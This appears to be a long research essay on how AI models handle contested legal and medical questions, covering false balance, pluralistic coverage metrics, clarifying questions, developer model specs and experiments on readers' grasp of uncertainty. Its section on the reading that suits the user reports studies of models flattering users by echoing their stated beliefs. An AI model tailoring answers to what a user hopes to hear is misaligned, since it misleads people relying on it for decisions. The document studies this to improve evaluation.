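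The need to act is a reason to recommend an action, while the other arguments are reasons to report the state of the law. An assistant can do both, so these arguments conflict less than they seem to. It can sometimes recommend an action that is reasonable under every reading. For example, the analyst could pay the tax on time and file a claim for a refund, which avoids an underpayment penalty but gives up the use of the money for a while. An ME/CFS patient could follow the kind of flexible activity plan that NICE allows. However, a person who pays the tax and then forgets to claim the refund has in effect permanently accepted the less favourable reading.

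### A preferred reading, its rival and what would decide

For a contested question, the best default seems to be a reply that gives a preferred reading, its main rival, and the fact or ruling that would decide between them. The reader gets a provisional answer and a way to check whether it still holds. This format can also expose weak reasoning, because an assistant that cannot name anything that would change its answer may not understand the dispute.

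The format works less well when no ruling or trial will arrive in time. The First Circuit may decide *Denham* on jurisdiction without settling the question, and the analyst's filing deadline will arrive either way. The reply therefore has to include what to do if the question is still open then. Similarly, an ME/CFS patient who must decide this month cannot wait for a better trial of graded exercise. Mentioning the missing trial still helps, because the patient learns that the advice might change and why.

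Some disputes have three or more serious readings. When several readings lead to the same result, as the liability and management readings do for the analyst, the reply only needs to give the strongest argument for each result. If every reading leads to a different tax bill, the user needs a short table.

When a medical choice depends on the patient's own values, as with many conditional recommendations, the assistant cannot settle it with outside facts and should ask about those values instead of announcing a preferred answer.

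Calling one reading "the better view" is most misleading when the assistant's preference is unreliable, because the phrase looks the same whether the assistant weighed the authorities or picked a side almost at random. If an assistant's preference changes when it repeats or rewords the question, it should present the readings side by side instead, although a stable preference may still be wrong.

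### False balance

False balance means presenting a poorly supported view and a well-supported one as if they had similar support. Researchers have mostly studied it in news reports. In 2013 Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke gave people articles about the discredited claim that vaccines cause autism. Readers of an article that presented both sides were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism, and more likely to think that experts were divided, than readers of one that reported only the evidence against a link.

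Presenting both sides may make it harder for readers to judge how much experts agree, even when they also see accurate numbers. In a 2016 study, Derek Koehler showed people how many economists on a panel took each side of various questions, such as the effect of a carbon tax. Some people also read a comment from one economist on each side. Those who read the comments distinguished less sharply between questions on which the panel largely agreed and questions that divided it, even though they had seen the counts. So if an assistant writes "most tax lawyers reject this" above two paragraphs of equal length, readers may still think the two readings have similar support.

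Megan Imundo and David Rapp found in 2022 that clear statements about the weight of the evidence reduced the effect of falsely balanced material about climate change. None of these experiments tested a chatbot's advice on a statute, and people may read a reply about their own tax bill more carefully than an article in a study. Still, the experiments give a good reason to leave out fringe views rather than include them with a warning.

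Models may also find disputes that don't exist. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) tests whether models can identify distinct viewpoints, using arguments from the debating site Kialo and discussions from Reddit. The models tended to overcount viewpoints. They also misread concessions, in which a writer grants the other side a point before arguing against that side. A lawyer might concede that old dictionaries describe limited partners as investors, then argue that the statute uses the term for a legal status. A model that misread this concession could report two positions where the lawyer has one. Telling an assistant to list every view would make the overcounting worse.

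A reading should meet three conditions before it goes into a reply:

- A competent expert could defend it to other experts, using at least one source that counts in the field.
- No controlling source has rejected it for this user's place and date.
- It would change the answer or the recommended action on this user's facts.

The theory that wages are not income fails the first condition. The liability reading fails the second for a Manhattan manager because the Second Circuit has already ruled on it. In Boston it meets the first two, but it fails the third for the analyst because the stronger management reading leads to the same result. For a Boston partner who helps run the firm, the liability reading meets all three because no other reading could exempt the profit share. An answer to that partner should give the reading a sentence and add that no appeals court now supports it.

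Any threshold can exclude minority views that later win. The liability reading would have met this one in 2025, when the Tax Court had rejected it but no appeals court had ruled and decades of IRS instructions supported it. That warning would have helped a reader in January 2026. The conditions could still exclude a sound argument that nobody has made yet. An assistant that thinks it has found one should present it as new and untested.

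The third condition needs an exception for views the user has already heard, because the user will still remember them if the assistant leaves them out. If someone asks whether wages are really income, the assistant should explain that courts have consistently rejected the theory that they aren't.

### Answers that cover the range of reasonable views

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) introduced the term Overton pluralism for replies that contain every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that people consider acceptable in public debate. The paper contrasts Overton pluralism with distributional pluralism, in which a model's answers over many calls match the spread of opinion in a population. Distributional pluralism would serve the analyst badly. If 60 percent of tax lawyers favoured exemption, a model could tell 60 percent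 of analysts that they were exempt and the rest that they were not, without telling any of them about the dispute.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how much of this range models cover. They asked 1,208 people in the United States three questions each, from a set of 60 about values and politics. Participants voted on one another's statements, and the researchers used the votes to group people with similar views. Each participant also rated, from 1 to 5, how well replies from eight models represented their own perspective. A reply counted as covering a viewpoint if the people who held that viewpoint gave the reply an average rating of at least 4. The reply's score was the share of the question's viewpoints that it covered.

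On a question about gun control, for example, the researchers found six viewpoints. A reply that covered two of them would score 2/6, or 0.33. If 61 percent of participants held one of those two views and 5 percent held the other, a version of the score weighted by popularity would be 0.66.

The eight models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of them represented it raised the score only to 0.687. On the weighted version, the average was 0.48. A reply that covered only the largest group on every question would have scored 0.524, more than every model except DeepSeek V3. Larger groups may be harder to satisfy, because people who share a broad view still disagree about whether a particular reply expresses it.

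These scores come from models released in 2025 or earlier and from questions chosen to exclude specialised knowledge, so they don't show how well current models describe a split among tax lawyers or cardiologists. The scores also depend on what the grader checks. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same benchmark with an AI grader, but its grader checks whether the reply contains at least one clear perspective that matches a person's view, rather than estimating whether that person would feel the whole reply represents their view. This change suits replies with several readings, since someone who favours the management reading could find it stated fairly and still dislike the paragraph that follows.

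Coverage alone also rewards padding. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs it with a measure of validity. If H is the set of views that people actually support or consider defensible, and M is the set in the model's reply, then

coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H| and validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|.

Suppose experts would defend two readings in the analyst's case. A reply that gives both, plus two frivolous theories, has a coverage of 2/2 (the share of defensible readings it includes) but a validity of only 2/4 (the share of its readings that are defensible). A reply that gives only the management reading has a coverage of 1/2 and a validity of 1. A benchmark for contested questions needs to measure both coverage and validity, which correspond to recall and precision, the two components of an F1 score.

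The choice of H matters most. The 2024 paper counts an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. Popular support is a fair test for opinions about gun control, but it doesn't make a mistaken belief about tax defensible. For professional questions, H should contain the readings that competent experts would defend.

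Poole-Dayan and colleagues also found that, across seven models and 15 political questions, models that covered more views tended to seem more politically slanted. The correlation between coverage and neutrality was −0.41, which could easily arise by chance with only seven models. Coverage and neutrality are still worth distinguishing, because an answer such as "Some limited partners owe the tax and others do not" is neutral but describes neither reading.

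### The reading that suits the user

Most people who ask about the limited-partner exception want to be exempt, and evidence of that preference may change an assistant's answer. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) breaks people's responses to a question into separate claims and counts how many of those claims a model's reply covers. Coverage fell systematically when the model was given the user's beliefs. An analyst who writes "I'm fairly sure limited partners are exempt" may therefore get a narrower account of the law than one who asks an open question.

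This failure can be hard to see in a model's overall record. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) notes that a model can express a wide range of views across all its users and still repeat each user's own view back to them. If it told managers that they were exempt and IRS examiners that managers owed the tax, both readings would appear in its output, but neither group would see the opposing reading it needed. The paper traces this tendency partly to training. A system that learns from people's ratings can amplify any preference they have for replies that agree with them.

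One way to detect whether a model sides with whoever is asking is to have each party to a conflict tell the story. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* does this with personal conflicts in the style of a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. A model that finds both narrators blameless is siding with the asker, while one that blames both is too critical. The paper's proposed training method gave the lowest rate of siding with both narrators, and the resulting model blamed both about as often as it sided with both.

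The same test would work for tax. Researchers could describe the analyst's job twice, once writing as the analyst, who hopes to be exempt, and once as a colleague who thinks the analyst should pay. The assistant should prefer the same reading in both replies and describe the rival reading the same way. Checking for errors in both directions matters here too, because an assistant that learned to resist flattery by always recommending payment would lead some people to pay tax they did not owe.

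A user may openly ask for help arguing one side. An analyst who has decided to claim the exemption can reasonably ask for the best argument in its favour, just as a client would ask a lawyer. The assistant can write that argument as long as it makes clear that the argument is advocacy and keeps its own assessment separate.

### When to ask for facts first

The analyst supplied every relevant detail, but most people don't know which details are relevant. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested this in *LexPilot* (2026) with 16 undergraduates, eight of whom studied law. Each student read about a real Chinese civil case for two minutes, then wrote a request for legal advice from memory, as the plaintiff. Experts had marked the details each dispute depended on. The law students included 86.6 percent of these details, and the other students included 68.1 percent in messages that were nearly as long.

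The study is small, and the students described a stranger's case after a brief look. Real clients know their own affairs better, though they may also leave out facts that embarrass them. The difference between the two groups is still informative because both had the same material. The students without legal training left out more than twice the share of key details that the other group did, probably because they did not realise those details mattered. Asking people to "mention anything relevant" is unlikely to fix that.

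Models do little about missing facts unless prompted. When Zhang and colleagues gave three advanced models requests that lacked essential facts, the models explicitly told the user so in only 4.2 to 7.3 percent of cases and predicted a verdict straight away in 34.4 to 41.3 percent.

The main benchmark used 432 Chinese judgments. For each, the researchers prepared one complete consultation and one that omitted facts the court had relied on. They instructed ten models to ask a question when an important fact was missing and to give a verdict otherwise. Claude Opus 5 distinguished the two kinds of consultation best, with an average F1 score of 0.72, while random guessing would score about 0.5. When the instructions required a question, it asked at least one relevant and answerable question in 74 percent of the incomplete consultations.

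Another language model then played the client and answered the questions from the case file. The questions helped, but the models' verdict predictions were still on average 23.84 percent worse, in relative terms, than with complete consultations. Real clients may also be harder to interview than a simulated one that answers promptly and truthfully.

An assistant should ask for a missing fact when it would change the answer and the user can probably supply it. For the fund manager, that fact is whether the job includes a role in running the firm. A Boston manager who helps run the firm would owe the tax under both the Tax Court's test and the management reading. Without that role, the answer is contested, as it is for the analyst. The assistant doesn't need to ask how many hours the manager works, because the manager has already said the job is full time.

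Questions can also delay an answer needlessly. Zhang and colleagues designed their instructions to err towards asking too often, because they considered a premature verdict more harmful. That may be right for a lawsuit, but someone who asks whether guaranteed payments for services are taxable needs an answer without a series of questions first. In a possible emergency, urgent advice has to come before any questions.

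### What developers tell their models to do

In the constitution it released for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to express exactly as much confidence as it has. The company considers deliberate vagueness to avoid controversy a failure of honesty, and it also warns against needless caveats. On political and moral questions that divide informed people, Claude should by default give balanced information and keep its own opinion to itself. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly and avoid false balance.

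OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, announced a new version of the company's rules. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, under the Model Spec, models should be truthful about their uncertainty and strengthen people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that a model may take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. It should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

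*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the Spec's guidance on ambiguous requests as covering all the possibilities where the model can, and seeking clarification as needed. A model can raise considerations that the user has overlooked, but it should not treat its guess about the user's eventual decision as "a decision the user has already made". This guidance suits the side-by-side format, since the analyst might care more about avoiding a penalty than about saving tax. It also allows the model to give a preferred reading, provided the analyst remains free to reject it.

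Both companies therefore rule out the flat answer when their model recognises that a question is contested, and both give reasons to avoid an empty disclaimer. Their general principles fit several of the other formats, so the choice among them depends on worked examples and training. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. That is a serious weakness for contested questions, because being honest about the dispute and being useful to someone with a deadline can require different replies. An example in which the analyst has to file before the First Circuit rules would teach a model more than one in which it only has to admit that it is unsure.

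The rules are also aims, not descriptions of behaviour. As Constantin notes, OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

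## Measuring whether readers understand the dispute

A reply can describe both tests accurately and still leave the Boston analyst misunderstanding the law. The analyst might conclude that the tax on guaranteed payments is also in doubt, or that the assistant failed to look up the right answer. Researchers can find such misunderstandings only by testing readers, but many experiments on AI answers measure something easier, such as trust.

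### Five outcomes

Studies often merge five outcomes that can occur separately. In the examples, the analyst has read a reply that favors the exemption, gives the Tax Court's opposing test and mentions the pending appeal.

| Outcome | What the analyst should take away | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Part of the answer is disputed | Remembers only "you are exempt" |
| Location | The dispute affects the profit share but not guaranteed payments | Thinks that everything is in doubt |
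| Source | Courts have read the exception differently | Thinks that the assistant's information is out of date |
| Belief | Exemption is the better view but far from certain | Feels sure of it, or treats it as a coin toss |
| Action | Check for a ruling before filing and consider disclosure | Files without doing either |

Success on one outcome is weak evidence of success on another. For example, an analyst who thinks everything is in doubt still recalls that there is a dispute, and an analyst who pays an adviser to handle the whole return may act sensibly without understanding any of the reply.

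Measuring trust does not measure any of the five. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,002 British adults, in which between 63 and 70 percent trusted information from chatbots at least somewhat on topics that included health and legal matters. Someone who believes every answer and someone who believes only the well-supported ones could both choose "somewhat". A fall in trust is equally hard to interpret, because a reader who has become suspicious of the assistant may doubt the settled claims too.

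Satisfaction is a worse measure, because people can prefer a false answer to an honest refusal. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions each, with a mix of correct and false answers. For most participants, two or four of the replies were refusals. People rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones, but were still more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. Satisfaction with unexplained refusals averaged about 1.2 on a five-point scale. Training a model on such ratings would also reward guessing.

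### What people believe about an answer

The best-known evidence on readers' beliefs comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). For each of 40 questions, 301 participants read a model's answer and explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they calculated from its token probabilities and did not show to participants.

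One of their measures, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The three models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' probabilities were therefore useful for telling which answers were wrong, but readers got very little of that information from the explanations.

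Across all versions of the experiment, longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their overall AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the reply contained only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". In one version, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Explaining a dispute in detail carries the same risk, since four paragraphs on the management reading might convince the analyst of it by their length alone.

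Phrases that expressed doubt lowered readers' confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated matching the phrase to the model's confidence by keeping only the responses in which a participant had happened to see the matching phrase. People's estimates were more accurate in these responses. But on the multiple-choice questions, where participants chose their own answer after reading the model's, they were right no more often. Most lacked the knowledge to correct a doubtful answer, as a client without legal training usually would.

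The exact wording of an answer can matter a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer that opened with a given phrase.

| Phrase before the answer | People who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

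People clearly distinguish doubt from certainty, but the differences between phrases in the middle are less reliable. Every percentage is a multiple of four, so each phrase may have had as few as 25 responses, and four people could account for the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure".

In both studies, readers had to judge whether a model had found the one correct answer. On a contested question, a suitable degree of belief has to match a different standard, such as the range of probabilities a panel of tax lawyers would accept.

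### Whether people can locate the doubt

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether readers benefit from seeing which parts of an answer are uncertain. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with prewritten answers from GPT-4o-mini. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could open links or search the web before deciding.

A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty information. The others saw one of three displays: a bar with a single score for the whole answer, a diagram that scored each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words. The shading was based on token probabilities, and the model estimated the other scores itself.

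| Display | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Words | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

No display made people significantly more accurate. Word shading increased agreement with the AI, and the researchers found no sign that the increase was limited to correct answers. The other two displays made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw the diagram also checked less, opening links on 31.8 percent of questions compared with 55.7 percent for people who saw no uncertainty information. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer from it. Participants may have felt that it was, but their accuracy did not significantly improve.

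The scores may be at fault rather than the displays. The researchers did not screen out confidently wrong answers, because real users would encounter them too, so the experiment cannot distinguish people who misread a good cue from people who followed a bad one. The researchers also measured participants' actions and confidence but never asked them which claims were doubtful.

Word-level scores seem especially unsuitable for legal disputes. A model may assign similar probabilities to "exempt" and "excluded", which mean the same thing to the analyst, but a high probability to "limited partner", the term the litigation is about.

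*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that picks out the doubtful parts of a long answer, ranks them, and explains what might be wrong with each and how to check it. Eighteen people used it to prepare a text for a teammate when they could check only five statements. Each person also did the task with a simpler display that labelled every sentence with low, medium or high support.

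With U-Lens, people wasted an average of 0.13 of their five checks on statements with no error, compared with 1.75 with the simpler labels. They finished in about 22 minutes instead of 29, and independent raters rated their notes for the teammate higher. They also judged 72.5 percent of the checked statements correctly, up from 62.5 percent, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant.

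These results show that the system directed people to the right places, which is useful. They are weaker evidence of understanding, because a person could do well by working down the system's list. Six of the 18 worried that the list broke up their reading or drew their attention away from what it left out. A reader who relied on the list could miss a dispute that the system had missed. To measure understanding, researchers would have to remove the markings and then ask readers which claims were in doubt.

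U-Lens also looks for likely factual errors, but a contested claim is not an error. If the analyst opened a source to check the claim that "limited partners who do not manage are exempt", a law firm's article on the Fifth Circuit could seem to confirm it. The explanation next to the claim would have to state that courts disagree, so that the analyst would know to look for a decision on the other side.

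### Doubt about the machine and disagreement among experts

Readers may respond to whether an AI system presents a doubt as its own, as well as to how strong the doubt is. In a 2024 experiment with 404 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues added expressions of uncertainty to an AI system's answers to medical questions. First-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" made people less likely to accept the system's answers and more likely to answer correctly themselves. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have arisen by chance.

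"The courts disagree" is also impersonal, so readers may pay it less attention than an admission of ignorance. An assistant could probably make the analyst more cautious by writing "I'm not sure", but the analyst would then attribute the uncertainty to the assistant's ignorance instead of the courts' disagreement. Someone who makes that mistake will ask another chatbot, and may accept a flat answer from it as what the first assistant didn't know.

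Some of the refusals in Nahar and colleagues' experiment gave a reason, either that the system could not find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. This came close to testing whether people notice the difference between the two. Giving a reason raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 when two of the 18 replies were refusals, but had no significant effect when there were four. It made no difference which reason people saw. They may have overlooked the distinction, or they may have understood it and disliked both refusals equally. The experiment cannot show which, because nobody asked them why the system had refused.

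Research on science communication suggests that people dislike disagreement among experts more than shared uncertainty. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes a comparison of expert opinions on whether aluminium is linked to Alzheimer's disease. Experts seemed less credible when half said studies showed a link and half denied it than when all agreed the matter was uncertain. The review also reports an experiment that points the other way, in which readers of news about cancer research trusted the medical profession more when outside researchers, not the study's own scientists, raised the doubts.

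Gretton and Mastroianni conclude in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (2025) that people often react badly to disagreement but usually react neutrally or well to technical uncertainty, such as a margin of error. In one experiment they cite, conflicting messages about whether red meat causes cancer reduced trust in scientists. The reduction was larger when researchers or findings disagreed than when a single source changed its advice. Their article is a commentary on selected studies, though it covers a wide range.

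Some loss of confidence is appropriate when a qualified person disagrees. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 320 people in total, using short news articles in which a scientist made a claim and another professor called it debatable. Readers believed the claim less, and trusted the original scientist less, when the critic worked in the relevant field. The lower belief is reasonable, since an expert's objection is better evidence than an outsider's, but the lower trust is harder to justify because competent scientists often disagree. Every article contained a critic, so the experiments do not show how much criticism lowers belief compared with no criticism.

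Readers were less careful about motives, and those outside the student sample largely ignored whether the critic had a financial or personal interest in the matter. A reader of tax commentary might similarly give a fund industry group's view of the exception the same weight as an independent scholar's.

People also differ in how they explain disagreement. *Why do scientists disagree?* separates causes in the experts, such as incompetence and bias, from the complexity of the world they study. In earlier surveys described by van Antwerpen and colleagues, people with less education were more likely to blame incompetence, while those with more education tended to blame complexity, chance or bias. An analyst who knows that judges disagree about the exception could therefore still misunderstand the dispute by assuming that one side had not read the statute. Stating what the judges disagree about,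 such as whether "limited partner" names a status or a role, might prevent this.

### Choosing the convenient view

When an answer describes a dispute instead of giving a single conclusion, readers can adopt whichever expert opinion suits them, and they may do so without noticing.

In a 1995 experiment, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the same documents from a Texas lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. One person in each pair played the injured motorcyclist and the other played the defendant, and they tried to agree on a payment. Of the pairs who learned their roles before reading the documents, 28 percent failed to settle, compared with 6 percent of those who learned their roles afterwards. People who knew their side from the start apparently read the evidence in its favour and expected a judge to do the same.

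The analyst always knows which side they hope is right. If they want to be exempt, a reply with a fair paragraph on each side could leave them more confident that they are, because it gives them respectable authority for that view.

Other research found less sign of this. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran four experiments and a field test on the BBC News website, covering topics such as climate change and immigration. People's existing beliefs affected how much they trusted a fact but not how they responded to the uncertainty about it. The two results are compatible, because readers given a range around an immigration figure have no rival expert to side with and gain no money from preferring one end of it. The lawsuit is closer to the analyst's situation, although it involved bargaining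 rather than private advice.

### What people do next

An explanation can make people rely more on an answer, whether or not it is right. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, showed 308 people a fictional model's answers to difficult factual questions. Some answers included an explanation, clickable sources or both. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on incorrect ones.

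People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. That is sensible for a factual question, but it could cause trouble for contested ones. If a reply gives "you owe no tax" under one test and "you owe the tax" under another, a hurried reader might see a contradiction and dismiss all of it. Naming the court beside each test would make it clear that the judges disagree and the assistant is not contradicting itself.

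A pilot study for the same paper, in which 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, included some legal questions with yes-or-no answers, such as whether collecting rainwater is illegal in Colorado. In 2025, Eike Schneiders, Tina Seabrooke and colleagues studied longer legal advice in three experiments with 288 members of the public. When people did not know who had written the advice, they were more willing to act on advice from a language model than on advice from a lawyer. In a separate experiment, people could tell the two kinds of advice apart more often than chance. Willingness to act is closer to behaviour than trust is, but it doesn't measure whether people noticed which parts of the advice were open to argument.

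General warnings may change attitudes without improving decisions. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual one-line disclaimer with a series of cards describing specific risks, with examples. The 500 participants then read five sample health conversations with a chatbot. People who had seen the cards rated their trust in AI for health information at 2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.13 for the disclaimer alone, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks. Adding an explanation of how language models produce errors had no clear further effect.

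The cards did not make people more confident about when to use AI, although the researchers had hoped for this too. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Confidence of this kind is a doubtful measure of understanding. Among people who saw only the disclaimer, those who knew less about language models were more confident that they could judge when to rely on one. If these people had learned from the cards how hard that judgement is, their confidence should have fallen. The trial also did not measure what anyone did with an answer. Its cards described risks of AI in general, so a reader could understand all of them and still not know which sentence of a particular reply doctors would dispute.

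### A test with settled and disputed claims

None of these experiments asked people to sort the claims in an answer into settled and disputed ones. Such a test would be fairly easy to run. A panel of experts would first classify each claim, as it would for a benchmark. Participants would then read an answer and, with the answer no longer visible, mark each claim on a list as settled or disputed. The list should restate the claims in new words so that participants cannot match phrases.

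It should also include claims that follow from the answer but do not appear in it. For example, the analyst's reply does not mention investors who do no work for the fund. A reader who understood the reply would realise that such an investor is exempt under both tests, and would mark that claim as settled.

Two rates summarise the results. The hit rate is the share of disputed claims that a reader marks as disputed. The false-alarm rate is the share of settled claims that the reader wrongly marks as disputed. Signal detection theory, which psychologists and engineers developed in the 1950s to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, combines them in a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d prime"):

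d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 0.50 is in the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. Higher rates have positive z values and lower rates have negative ones. For example, z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.90) is about 1.28. A reader with a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.50 therefore has a d′ of 0.84 − 0, or 0.84.

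Suppose another group reads an answer with a blanket disclaimer and marks 90 percent of the disputed claims as disputed, along with 90 percent of the settled claims. Their d′ is 1.28 − 1.28, which is zero, because the disclaimer made them doubt all the claims equally and did not help them tell which were disputed. The hit rate alone would rank this answer above the first one. Subtracting the false-alarm term corrects for this, because indiscriminate caution raises both rates.

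A flat answer can also produce a d′ of zero, if readers mark almost nothing as disputed. A second figure, the criterion, separates the two cases:

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

It is negative for people who tend to call claims disputed and positive for people who tend to call them settled. The rates below are invented.

| Answer that people read | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
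|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat answer | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.28 |
| Blanket disclaimer | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | −1.28 |
| Dispute mentioned but not located | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| Dispute located and explained | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.12 | 0.22 |

The results of Steyvers and colleagues give a rough idea of what to expect. If the ratings for correct and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.59 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.3, and an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.95. So a format that gave readers a d′ of 0.84 on disputes would let them separate the two kinds of claim much better than the participants in that study separated right answers from wrong ones.

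The test needs many claims. With 20 disputed and 20 settled claims, one reader's score of 0.84 would have a margin of error of about 0.8. The test could therefore compare formats across hundreds of people but could not grade an individual. Researchers must also adjust perfect scores, because z is infinite at a rate of 1 and negative infinity at 0. A common method adds half a response to each count and one to each total, so four hits out of four become 4.5 out of 5, or 0.90. Some participants should mark the claims without reading any answer, because people may already know, for example, that the question about taxes on wages is settled.

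### Source, stakes and delay

Sorting the claims tests whether participants can locate the dispute, but it only partly tests whether they remember it, because the list reminds them that some claims may be disputed. Participants should therefore describe in their own words what the answer said about the analyst's tax before they see the list. Anyone who writes only "exempt" has forgotten the dispute or thought it unimportant.

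For each claim that people mark as disputed, the test should then ask why it is in doubt. The options could be that courts disagree, that the assistant lacks current information, or that the answer depends on facts nobody has given. Each option has to be correct for some of the answers. Otherwise a person could get full marks by always choosing "courts disagree".

To measure belief, researchers could ask participants to estimate the chance that a court would exempt the analyst, then compare the estimates with the range that the panel considers reasonable. Half the participants could imagine that they are the analyst and half that they are the IRS examiner. If the two groups read the same reply but give very different estimates, the format has not kept them from choosing the view that suits their role.

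Measuring how readers act requires a choice with money at stake. Participants could start with $10 of real money and decide how to report a payment on which the tax would be $4. They can pay the tax, leave the payment out and disclose this for a fee of 10 cents, or leave it out without disclosing. Those who leave it out and lose in court owe the tax, and those who did not disclose also pay a 20 percent penalty, or 80 cents. The game does not include refunds, interest or the chance of escaping an audit.

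| Choice | Money left if the court exempts the payment | Money left if the court taxes it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the tax | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| Leave it out and disclose | $9.90 | $5.90 |
| Leave it out without disclosing | $10.00 | $5.20 |

Each choice is best for a different kind of claim. Paying is best for a guaranteed payment, which is certainly taxable. Leaving the money out without disclosure is best for the investor who does no work, whose payment is certainly exempt. Disclosure earns the most on average when the chance of losing is between 12.5 and 97.5 percent, which covers almost any contested claim. The researchers would draw the court's decision at random, using the panel's estimate of the odds. Participants who doubt everything would waste 10 cents on every exempt payment, and those who missed the dispute would risk the penalty.

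Researchers should repeat the questions after several weeks, because the analyst may read the reply in November and file in April. People can remember a message longer than their reasons for doubting it, so the message can become more persuasive over time, which psychologists call a sleeper effect. In a 2004 review, Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín found that the effect was stronger when people received the reason for doubt after the message. Researchers could therefore compare replies that open with the dispute and replies that leave it to the end, since readers might understand the dispute equally well on the first day but differ a month later.

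The retest could also include a new ruling. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* describes a trial in which people read about a Covid vaccine's effectiveness and later learned that it worked less well than they had been told. According to Gretton and Mastroianni, trust in the government's representative generally fell, but less among people whose first message had acknowledged uncertainty. Mentioning the dispute might help the analyst in the same way. If the First Circuit adopted the Tax Court's test, someone who had read the flat answer might decide the assistant was useless, while someone who had read about the appeal would know what had changed and could correct the return.

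### Participants with nothing at stake

Most participants in these experiments on AI answers took part online for pay, roughly $11 to $12 an hour in three of the studies. Researchers chose the questions, which were about illnesses the participants did not have or facts they did not need. It is hard to predict how this distorts the results, because an analyst with a $40,000 tax bill would probably read more carefully than a paid participant but would also be much more eager to find one answer.

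The samples are selective too. Villavicencio and colleagues accepted only people with a degree, experience of language models and a good record on the recruitment site, then excluded 83 of their 275 recruits for failing screening or attention checks. The remaining participants were probably better readers than the general public. They also saw a search tool beside each answer, which may have reminded them to check.

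Small payments, such as those in the tax game, motivate people to concentrate but do not reproduce the fear of an audit or the relief of a welcome answer. Researchers could instead recruit people with real questions, for example through a university tax clinic. Giving these clients a flat answer to a contested question would be unethical, but researchers could randomly assign them to one of two formats that both disclose the dispute. Later they could ask whether clients had looked for a new ruling, disclosed the position or seen an adviser. A clinic might see only a few dozen such clients a year, so an online test would first have to narrow the choice to two formats.
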